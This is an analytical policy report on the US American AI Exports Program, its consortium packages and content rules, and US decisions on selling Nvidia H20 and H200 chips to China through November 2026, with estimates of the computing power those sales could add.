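"Country of concern" currently means China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The ban extends to companies under Chinese majority ownership and to subcontractors and local partners. *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), another firm's note on Mondaq, describes this as a near-total exclusion of Chinese companies and technology. The exclusion is not total because the department asks consortia to disclose Chinese products in the hardware layer but does not rule them out in every case, so a server with some Chinese components could apparently still be part of a package.

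The department presumes that a package meets its content test if American content makes up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value. Approval does not strictly require reaching that share, and the department can still reject a package for other reasons if it does. The department counts value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. It does not explain how much of the value of a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan would count, which could decide whether many packages reach 51 per cent.

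The rules on models are stricter. A consortium may use an open-weight model from another country if an American company adapts, secures and supports it, but the department will not accept an open model that a Chinese company developed. This exclusion partly addresses the worry that American chips abroad will end up running Chinese models, but it covers only the models the consortium supplies.

The department allows one exception for friendly countries with their own AI industries. A foreign company may provide the AI model or most of the hardware in a package for its home country if the Secretary of Commerce decides that this serves the American national interest. The department calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise. For example, a French developer could supply the model in a package for France but not in one for Morocco.

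### From proposal to the government's menu

There are two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers a complete system and doesn't need a buyer when it applies. If the department approves its package, American diplomats and trade officials add it to a menu they present to foreign governments and companies. An on-demand consortium forms to pursue one deal and has to supply only the layers the customer wants.

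A pre-set consortium must name at least one target country or region, describe the foreign competition there and explain how its offer would serve American interests. The International Trade Administration wrote that a proposal is generally stronger when buyers have shown demand, are choosing between American and Chinese technology, and might respond to American diplomacy. These criteria would steer the programme towards the contested markets that Trump's policy clause describes, but officials may approve a package for any other market if they think it would advance the national interest.

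The Secretary of Commerce makes that judgement after consulting the departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy and the White House science office. The officials consider four things:

- whether the proposal follows the programme's rules
- how far it would advance the order's goals
- its national security risks, including who would use the system
- its cybersecurity

The review uses no fixed scores and does not rank proposals against each other. The department promised to approve every proposal it finds to be in the national interest, so consortia do not compete for a limited number of places.

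Approval, which the department calls designation, can bring one or more kinds of help. Officials can introduce the consortium to foreign governments and argue for its bid. They can speed up the review of its export licence applications and refer it to federal lenders and insurers. Trump's order lists loans and guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance, and feasibility studies. The department promises none of this help, and BIS may still refuse a licence after a faster review.

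Faster review is worth less to each company as more companies get it. Suppose BIS has a backlog of 600 applications and decides 100 a month, so a new applicant waits six months. If designated consortia had filed 60 of the 600 and BIS reviewed those first, it could clear them in under three weeks. If they had filed 400, their last application would wait four months. These numbers are hypothetical, but lawyers writing on Mondaq mentioned reports of large licensing backlogs and many staff departures at the department, which they thought made the offer of faster review especially attractive.

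### The record up to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | The Commerce Department launches the programme and then asks for public comment |
| 17 November 2025 | It extends the comment period at the industry's request |
| 16 March 2026 | It announces that consortia will be able to apply from April |
| 1 April 2026 | Applications open for pre-set consortia |
| 30 June 2026 | Applications close |
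| 16 November 2026 | The department names the first 33 packages |
| 30 November 2026 | Date set for on-demand applications to open |

Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* dates the launch to 21 October, the 90th day after the order. The department was still late in substance, because Trump had told it to "establish and implement" the programme by then and it had only begun to ask companies how the programme should work. It took another five months to invite proposals.

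The on-demand route took even longer. In March, the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) described a call for both kinds of consortium. Two weeks later, the department invited only pre-set consortia and left on-demand consortia to future guidance. Companies with a particular customer in mind therefore had to wait until the end of November or put together a complete stack that the customer might not have wanted.

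The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (July 2026). It had aimed to check each for completeness within 14 working days and to decide within another 60 days. On that schedule, a complete proposal that arrived on the last day should have had an answer by about 20 September, eight weeks before the department named any packages. Some applicants may have heard privately before the department announced them.

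By the time of the announcement, the American AI Exports Program had become the American SI Exports Program. Since an executive order of September 2026, US government documents have called artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (SI), a term that does not by itself mean AI beyond human ability. The National AI Center, which receives proposals, became the National SI Center. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes it as the main national gateway for exports of the technology.

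*Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal's version of an agency report, counts 19 anchor companies leading the 33 packages, several of them leading more than one. They include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. The 33 packages equal 42 per cent of the number of applications. The department called them a first group, so some of the other applications may still be under review.

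*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the package from Salesforce, a business software company. It includes Salesforce's own cloud system, data management by Informatica, and AI agents that run on Salesforce's models and those of other companies. Because cloud services count as part of the hardware layer, and the department had promised to interpret the layers broadly, a "full-stack" package can look more like a software subscription than a new data centre full of American chips.

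There is little sign of sales yet. The Free Press Journal pointed out that selection gives a consortium access to government support but no export contract. Neither that newspaper nor *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a summary of the announcement on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, mentions a foreign buyer, a signed sale, a loan or any package's target country. This is unsurprising two weeks after approval, since governments take months or years to buy large computer systems. For now, the number of packages measures interest among American suppliers rather than foreign customers.

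The programme's National Champion Enterprises are foreign companies in packages for their own countries. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, used a confusingly similar term for American companies. It described a plan to name more than two dozen of them "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A hypothetical bid against a Chinese supplier

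Suppose Indonesia's health ministry wants an AI system that helps hospital doctors read scans and write notes in Indonesian. A Chinese company offers Huawei chips, an open Chinese model and medical software, with a loan from a state bank. An American cloud company leads a rival consortium with a chip designer, a data-labelling company, a model developer, a security company and a maker of hospital software. The consortium's package costs $100 million, including $70 million for hardware.

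The consortium needs $35.7 million of American value in the hardware to benefit from the content presumption. If the chips cost $40 million and the department counts 40 per cent of that as American, they contribute $16 million. The remaining $19.7 million must come from the other $30 million of equipment and services, so about two-thirds of that value must be American. If the consortium falls short, the anchor company can still ask for approval on national-interest grounds. It has a strong case because a real buyer is choosing between American and Chinese technology.

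Once the department approves the package, federal finance could make the bid more competitive. For a loan of P at a yearly interest rate r over n years, the equal yearly payment is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

The prices and interest rates below are assumptions, and all three loans run for ten years.

| Offer | Price | Interest rate | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American package, commercial loan | $100 million | 9% | $15.6 million |
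| American package, federal loan | $100 million | 6% | $13.6 million |
| Chinese package, state bank loan | $80 million | 5% | $10.4 million |

The federal loan removes nearly two-fifths of the difference in yearly cost. The consortium has to justify the remaining $3.2 million a year with faster chips, a better model or more reliable delivery. Huawei's chip shortage would help the consortium compete on delivery. The American ambassador could press these points with the minister, and a federal agency could pay for a feasibility study.

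Licensing depends on who will own the chips. Until November 2026, a company could send chips to Indonesia without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on the same day as the list of 33 packages, introduced a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips going to a company headquartered in the United States are exempt if the company meets reporting requirements. If the American cloud company runs the hospital system in its own data centre, it needs no licence under this requirement and gains nothing from priority review. If the ministry insists on owning the hardware, the consortium does need a licence, and the priority review that the same department offers approved exporters could save it months.

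### Sales that would have happened anyway

The programme has an effect only if it changes a buyer's decision. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) centred its criticism on this point in June 2026, before the department had approved any package. It argued that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue without it.

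In the Indonesian case, officials could announce a $100 million success whether the programme had added much or little to expected sales. If the government's help raised the American consortium's chance of winning from 40 to 55 per cent, the programme would add 15 per cent of $100 million, or $15 million, in expected sales. If the ministry already used the company's cloud and was 95 per cent likely to choose it, help that raised the chance to 97 per cent would add only $2 million.

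The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, had raised a related doubt soon after Trump signed the order. Its paper *Promoting the Stack* described the programme as an attempt to generalise the Gulf deals of May 2025, in which Washington could bargain with export licences. The paper said it was hard to predict what joining the programme would change where companies can simply ship their products.

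IAPS also concluded that two federal agencies would not greatly increase the finance open to American companies, even if they spent everything on AI. By its figures, the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, could lend about $100 billion more under its legal limit, and the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries, had $11 billion available. Those sums had to serve every industry, and Microsoft alone planned to spend the equivalent of nearly three-quarters of their total on AI in 2025. A partial loan could still persuade a company to enter a market or accept conditions it would otherwise refuse.

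The first list of anchor companies gives the critics some support. Microsoft and IBM have sold to foreign governments for decades, and Salesforce told Stan that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Governments such as Germany's and Japan's already know these companies. The companies might still need help in a country where they have no staff and a Chinese competitor offers a loan, so the programme's value depends heavily on which markets the packages are for.

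Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave the administration's best argument for government involvement at an event that IAPS describes. He argued that foreign governments, particularly in poorer countries, struggle to choose among American companies' many products, while Chinese companies sell simple, ready-to-use packages. He wanted to "make it easy for lots of folks to understand what's available". IAPS suggested another reason. A small country may bring a company too little revenue to justify a sales team, but the US government may still care a good deal about whose technology that country uses.

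Both arguments apply to small and poor markets but give little support to a package aimed at Western Europe. If officials gave most of their help to bids in countries where American companies had previously lost or stayed away, they would have a good reply to Winter-Levy and Tawil. The preference for contested markets in the April rules would tend to favor such bids, though officials are free to ignore it.

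### Customers who want to choose their own parts

A complete package suits a ministry with few engineers. A large bank or telecoms company is more likely to already have a cloud provider, and it may want to compare several models or keep its data with a local company. IAPS noted that companies rarely build dedicated infrastructure for a fixed list of applications, because AI models have many uses and change quickly. In the Indonesian example, much of the system would be idle at night, when fewer doctors would be using it. The researchers thought it unclear whether a consortium could let the customer use this spare capacity for something outside the proposal.

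IAPS also saw a tension between selling the full stack and the administration's wish for allies to build on American technology. If Americans supply everything from the chips to the hospital software, local companies have little left to build. A government that hopes to create its own software industry might prefer to buy only chips and a model, even at a higher price.

The department has partly met this objection. It allows local partners to install and maintain a system, and it lets the customer of a pre-set consortium buy only some of the five layers. The on-demand route goes further by letting the consortium itself leave out what the customer doesn't need. This flexibility has a drawback for the administration. IAPS thought full packages would encourage countries that buy American hardware to use American models and applications too, but a customer who buys only the chips doesn't commit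 to using American models or applications.

### Security conditions

Trump's order requires measures to protect the AI models and systems in a package, but leaves the companies to propose them. IAPS listed the missing details about these measures as something to watch for in the department's rules.

Those rules filled some of the gap. Each anchor member must describe its privacy and security measures and the American cybersecurity standards, or comparable ones, that it follows. The department cited two sets of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as examples. It also asks for a description of the consortium's system for complying with export controls. It set no minimum level of protection that applies to every package, whereas the Diffusion Rule required a company that wanted a universal authorisation to meet FedRAMP High.

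These measures mostly deal with hackers and do less to stop a customer from reselling chips or renting them to a Chinese company. IAPS had suggested that the department ask for documents showing how each consortium would prevent diversion and keep its services from helping an adversary's armed forces. A general description of a compliance programme covers only part of that, and a pre-set consortium may not yet know who its customers will be.

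The administration can reply that export law still applies to every package and that officials will examine each licence application. But that review covers only exports that need a licence, and exporters can sell advanced chips to many countries without one. There is also a good argument that packages are safer than chips sold on their own because, as IAPS observed, hardware that runs only American models for agreed purposes is much less likely to be diverted or misused. A consortium can enforce such limits if it keeps control of the data centre, but has to rely on the customer's promises if it hands over the servers and leaves.

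### The difference from ordinary export promotion

American officials helped exporters long before 2025. The Commerce Department's Advocacy Center supports American companies that bid for foreign government contracts. In *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026), the department claims that it has secured deals worth $383 billion since January 2025, more than five times the figure for the same period under Biden. That total counts all the deals that companies won with the center's support, including any they would have won without it. The federal lenders could also already finance AI projects.

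On the programme's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce describes it as an addition to these services. Trump's order created no new fund, and the department kept the right to support American companies outside the programme. What is new is mainly the way officials organise their help:

- They promote a list of approved packages to foreign buyers, where an exporter used to come to them with a particular contract in mind.
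- They link sales promotion to export licensing, so that a company can gain faster review by accepting the programme's rules on Chinese suppliers and American ownership.
- The Secretary of State, working through a group of economic agencies, coordinates finance and diplomacy under a single strategy for AI exports.

In the last change, Trump told the State Department to study foreign regulations that make American products less competitive and to help partner countries adopt rules that suit American AI. IAPS expected diplomats to work on obstacles such as data privacy law and limits on foreign investment. Some governments may welcome the help, but European officials, who regard their privacy law as a protection for citizens, could see it as pressure.

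The State Department also has a smaller project, called the Pax Silica AI Assistance Project. In August 2026 the department announced that it would seek to commit up to $50 million, working with Congress, to a digital system for verifying the origin of chips, minerals and AI equipment and speeding up their shipment between partner countries. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the department would begin with a trial at Panama's ports and customs offices. The project does not give buyers loans for American systems.

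The largest new sale of November 2026 was made outside both the menu and this project. A week after naming the 33 packages, the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, a national company, and up to 200,000 for American companies' data centres there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) presents the agreement as one of a series with Gulf governments and does not mention the exports programme. It lists conditions on physical access, remote access and checks on customers, with BIS monitoring compliance. Qatar negotiated those terms directly with the U.S. government, and a ministry in Nairobi that buys a smaller system from the menu may face much lighter ones.

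## Selling chips to China: the dependence argument

The exports programme barred Chinese companies from supplying any part of an American package. But before the administration approved any packages, it had begun to let Chinese companies buy American chips. Officials defended these sales with the dependence argument, the claim that selling American chips to a country keeps its developers on American technology and slows its own chip industry. Sacks had made a similar case for selling to the Gulf states, where he feared that Huawei would win any customers Washington turned away, but China was the country American officials were trying to hold back.

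### Decisions on the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the American limits on exports to China. It belongs to the same generation as the H100 but performs only about 15 per cent as many 8-bit calculations per second. This matters less for running models, which often depends more on memory than on calculation speed. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) rates the H20 as highly competitive per dollar for some of that work.

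In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence for the H20, which led to Nvidia's $5.5 billion charge. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) strongly supported the move and wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. The claim was wrong about raw computing speed, since the Institute for Progress figures imply that Huawei's Ascend 910C is about five times as fast.

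On 14 July Nvidia announced that it would soon resume sales, after the administration signalled that it would grant licences. Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia’s 4th best* (2025) reports that Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that in August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from AI chip sales in China. The administration therefore had trade and revenue reasons to allow sales, separate from the argument about developers' habits.

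Nvidia also wanted to sell a version of Blackwell, its newer generation of chips. Trump refused that autumn, but on 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 performs more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20.

BIS carried out the decision on 15 January 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800. An applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

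- the sale will not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States
- an independent American laboratory will test chips from every shipment before export
- the Chinese buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely

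BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Alibaba could therefore expect export licences to be easier to get for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

### The argument and its assumptions

Lutnick made the argument bluntly on television the day after Nvidia's July announcement. According to Quartz, he accepted that China could build its own chips and wanted America to stay "one step ahead of what they can build, so they keep buying our chips". He said Chinese developers would then "get addicted to the American technology stack". He described the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

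On the same day, Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei, according to Lowe's *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025). By December he was leading a group of officials who applied this reasoning to better chips. They argued that shipping advanced chips would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Trump added that sales would cut demand for chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Huang, who had the most to gain commercially, had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

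If the argument works, a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips writes its software for CUDA and orders fewer Ascends. Huawei then has less money for its next design and fewer skilled users to find the faults in its software. Its next chip arrives later or performs worse, so the Chinese company buys from Nvidia again. This depends on several assumptions:

- The Chinese government lets its companies buy.
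- American chips replace Chinese ones and do not simply add to China's total.
- Huawei's progress depends on customers and revenue more than on the machines and memory it cannot get.
- Developers who use Nvidia's tools go on needing them.
- Holding back the newest chips is enough to limit what China can do with older ones.

Congressional critics accepted part of this reasoning. In a letter of August 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed selling China chips no more than slightly better than the best it could make in commercially relevant numbers, while holding its total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. The committee thought this would also prolong Chinese dependence. Lutnick had proposed limiting the quality of the chips, and the committee wanted to limit their quantity as well.

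### Beijing's limits on purchases

The Chinese government soon began to block the sales. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting and told big technology companies to stop ordering H20s. Beijing had for years encouraged companies to use Chinese chips, so his remark probably sped up an existing policy. By December, Beijing had barred government-funded data centres and technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

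Chinese companies still wanted the H200. Alibaba and ByteDance asked Nvidia about large orders as soon as Trump announced his decision. Chinese officials held emergency meetings, and Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) mentions a proposal to make companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200. Sacks's argument depended on China accepting the H200, but by mid-January he had said that China was "rejecting" it, according to a headline cited in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

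On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. The companies held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States for Washington to collect the 25 per cent fee that made the sales attractive to Trump.

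Deliveries had begun by 14 July, when Kessler testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He called them "very few" and "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters also quote him as saying there had been "minimal exports", and report that he gave Congress a confidential list of applications. He gave no public figure. FDD, a Washington think tank, objected in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that even small numbers pose a serious risk.

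Larger shipments followed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H20, H100 and H200) to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If all were H200s at a reported price of $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a source who said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. A company with 10,000 H200s would need nearly ten months to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, so the chips would be useful for research and smaller models but not enough to match the leading American laboratories.

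About 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At the same price, they would have cost over $16 billion, so most cannot have been part of that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales. American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, and Quaggin reports that very few H200s had reached either place by July. If both accounts are right, nearly the whole stockpile arrived within four months, and Beijing then kept it out of the mainland.

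On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* calls Huang the loudest advocate of these exports. He had resigned the week before, after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. NPR had not verified these claims. The halt may therefore have had more to do with politics in Washington than with Beijing's restrictions.

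In July, according to the same CNA article, Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited quantities of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese processors for inference, or running the finished models. This suits China well because its developers can use American chips for training, which Chinese chips do worst, while Huawei keeps a protected market for inference, which may soon account for most of the world's AI computing. This is almost the opposite of what Sacks wanted, because American sales help to train Chinese models but take few customers from Huawei.

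### Whether American chips replace Chinese ones

Huawei could not meet demand at home, so if a Chinese company received 10,000 H200s instead of 10,000 Ascends, another company would have bought the Ascends. Prices on the unofficial market also reflected the shortage. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

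The Institute for Progress had predicted this in December 2025. It argued that factory bottlenecks kept Chinese output below demand, so American sales would add to China's supply. It also expected Beijing to guarantee orders for Chinese chips through purchasing rules, whatever Washington did. BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reports that Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that the idea of discouraging Huawei by selling advanced chips was a "fantasy".

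Defenders of the sales have two replies that hold even if Huawei sells every chip it makes. First, more Nvidia chips might have kept Huawei from raising its prices, leaving it with less revenue. Second, skilled users may matter more to Huawei than revenue. If Washington cut off every American chip, Beijing might send more Ascend chips to DeepSeek and other expert developers, who would improve Huawei's software faster than a state-owned company running a chatbot could. The Institute for Progress considers this plausible but doubts that sales can now prevent it, because Beijing has already made DeepSeek work with Huawei even though DeepSeek owns Nvidia chips. Better software would also do little for Huawei without the equipment to make more chips.

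There is better evidence for the assumption that Chinese developers will keep needing Nvidia's tools. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The three companies would be unlikely to have placed such an order if they had lost interest in Nvidia's software, though CNA does not say how many cards have arrived.

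China's need for American chips may not last. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that Beijing often buys foreign technology to learn from it and build its own. In her view, Washington's imposing restrictions and then relaxing them has pushed China towards self-reliance and taught it that the United States will back down. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a camp within China favours buying American chips, arguing that the country must acquire the most advanced ones available to speed up its AI or fall seriously behind the United States. But even this camp wants the chips for faster progress in Chinese AI, which the dependence argument treats as a side effect.

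### How much computing power the sales could add

The Institute for Progress published its estimate just before Trump's December announcement. Its researchers forecast how much computing power each country would obtain from chips made in 2026, measured in units of Nvidia's B300, the flagship Blackwell chip. They then added H200 purchases to China's total in nine scenarios. They assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwells, getting 70 per cent as much computing power for the money, and that Beijing would contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies. They also allowed for some smuggled Blackwells. In some scenarios, making H200s for China meant making fewer Blackwells for other customers.

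With no chip sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 times as much new computing power as China if developers used 8-bit numbers, and 49 times as much if they used 4-bit numbers, which Blackwells can handle directly and H200s cannot. With unlimited H200 sales, the American advantage would fall to between 1.3 and 4.0 times with 8-bit numbers (the study's summary puts the low end at 1.2) and between 2.1 and 6.7 times with 4-bit numbers. The figures for unlimited sales show what might have happened in an open market, which BIS did not create.

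The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) estimates how many chips the January rule allowed companies to sell to China. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, and assumes that half were H200s and that three-quarters of those were in the United States. BIS's limit of 50 per cent of US sales then permits about 800,000 H200s for China. Adding AMD's equivalent chip and allowing for underestimated sales raises the ceiling to about one million. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a separate Center for a New American Security estimate of about two million H200s sold in the United States, which also implies a limit of one million.

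According to the Institute for Progress, one million chips would provide about four times as much computing power as China's own output for the year. That implies Chinese output equal to about 250,000 H100s, whereas Epoch AI's later figures for Huawei suggest a national total of about 1.1 million. The estimates may differ partly because Epoch included Ascend chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The table uses both figures and treats an H200 as one H100 equivalent.

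| H200s reaching China | Number | Addition to Chinese output of 1.1 million | Addition to Chinese output of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026, if all were H200s | 89,000 | 8% | 36% |
| Reported ceiling on Beijing's approvals | 200,000 | 18% | 80% |
| Stockpile in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 55% | 240% |
| Maximum under the January rule | 1,000,000 | 91% | 400% |
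| Three million in a year | 3,000,000 | 273% | 1,200% |

The last row is from the Council on Foreign Relations article, in which Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under Biden, wrote that sales of three million chips would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026. The figures in both columns support this, but BIS's limit later ruled out sales that large. The maximum the rule allowed would have nearly doubled China's new computing power, on the higher estimate of Chinese output. Kessler's "trivial" fairly described the deliveries he knew about in July, but it would not have fit the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong if Beijing had let them in.

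Nvidia's expected 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s. If three-quarters of that stays in the United States, the House committee's 10 per cent limit comes to about 1.7 million. Chinese factories would supply 1.1 million on the higher estimate, leaving room for roughly 600,000 H200s. That limit would therefore have allowed substantial sales, but the H200 is about a third faster than the Ascend 910C and might have failed the committee's requirement that exported chips be only marginally better than Chinese ones.

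American customers could also lose computing power when Nvidia makes new H200s for China. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a Blackwell B200 needs eight of the same kind. If memory limits production, making 100,000 H200s uses the memory for 75,000 B200s. A B200 calculates about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. The Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence of such a loss from the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia already had in stock, but strong evidence for new production. If so, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly made for China in early 2026 would have been hard to reconcile with BIS's condition on factory capacity.

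Lutnick's ranking of chips from best to fourth best is a poor measure of the computing power China could assemble, because a buyer can connect many older chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese laboratory could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50 per cent more money. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that the important question was whether China received a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

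### The change from May 2025

In May 2025 Kessler promised to keep American AI from adversaries. Eight months later, in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, he said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He had gone from treating Chinese purchases of advanced American technology as a danger to treating them as a benefit, provided that the exporter met the conditions.

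The administration could argue that it had always meant to withhold only the best chips. Sacks had said in May 2025 that the leading chips should not go to China, and Washington continued to ban Blackwell exports. But the Institute for Progress estimated that the January rule let China apply for about one million H200s, about 20 times the basic quota of 50,000 chips over three years that the Diffusion Rule had set for Poland, an American ally. China still had to obtain licences under stricter conditions, and Polish companies could have sought larger allowances through data-centre authorisations.

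The two sides also measure the American lead differently. McGuire describes US policy since 2022 as keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI, so the measure that matters is China's total computing power. Lutnick wanted the chips America sold to stay one step ahead of those China could make. Washington could meet his standard every year while Chinese developers bought enough chips to catch up.

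BIS justified its January rule differently from Lutnick. It wrote of maintaining American technological superiority and presented the conditions as a way to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. It did not mention addiction, dependence or Huawei's revenue. Trump continued to defend the sales. On 16 November 2026, the day BIS released its new controls on renting chips abroad, he said that selling chips below the most advanced level was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

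## What replaced the Diffusion Rule: the withdrawn draft and the November 2026 controls

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the federal regulations while officials argued over which chips to sell to China. BIS took 18 months to remove it, and the Commerce Department abandoned one replacement during that time.

### A rule that BIS ignored

In May 2025 BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). It published neither until November 2026. In the meantime the regulations contradicted BIS's policy. The Diffusion Rule had replaced an older list of destinations with a worldwide licence requirement, so an exporter who looked up the rules for Poland would have read that it needed a licence, and could have learned otherwise only from a press release.

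BIS kept enforcing the older requirements, which Mondaq describes as covering China, most countries in the Middle East, and Chinese companies anywhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not tell whether the parts of the Diffusion Rule that had simply written down earlier BIS guidance were still valid. Exporters relying on the rule's permissions, such as a licence exception for chip manufacturing, might reasonably have wondered whether BIS would honour them.

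### The draft of early 2026

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". The draft sorted buyers by the number of chips they planned to install. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relies on Reuters, describes three steps:

- For up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the exporter could get accelerated approval.
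- For a larger installation, the buyer would need the department's permission before anyone applied for a licence. It would also have to disclose its business activities, explain how it used the chips and let American officials inspect the site.
- An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would probably need its government to negotiate with Washington and give security assurances. It would also have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

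A GB300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so the first step ended at the equivalent of 3,400 H100s, twice the Diffusion Rule's yearly low-volume limit. The last step began at about 680,000, more than 13 times that rule's standard three-year quota for an entire country. The draft would therefore have let large buyers purchase far more chips if they accepted its conditions.

The investment condition came from the Gulf agreements. Saudi Arabia and the UAE reportedly had to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar spent on it in the United States. Similar terms elsewhere would have burdened buyers less than Tom's Hardware suggested when it concluded that their costs would double. A French company that had to build a second data centre in Texas would need to raise twice as much capital, but it would own the second data centre and could rent it out. Its loss would be the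 difference between what the Texan data centre earned and what the money could have earned elsewhere. Even so, a company that could barely finance the first data centre might have to abandon the project.

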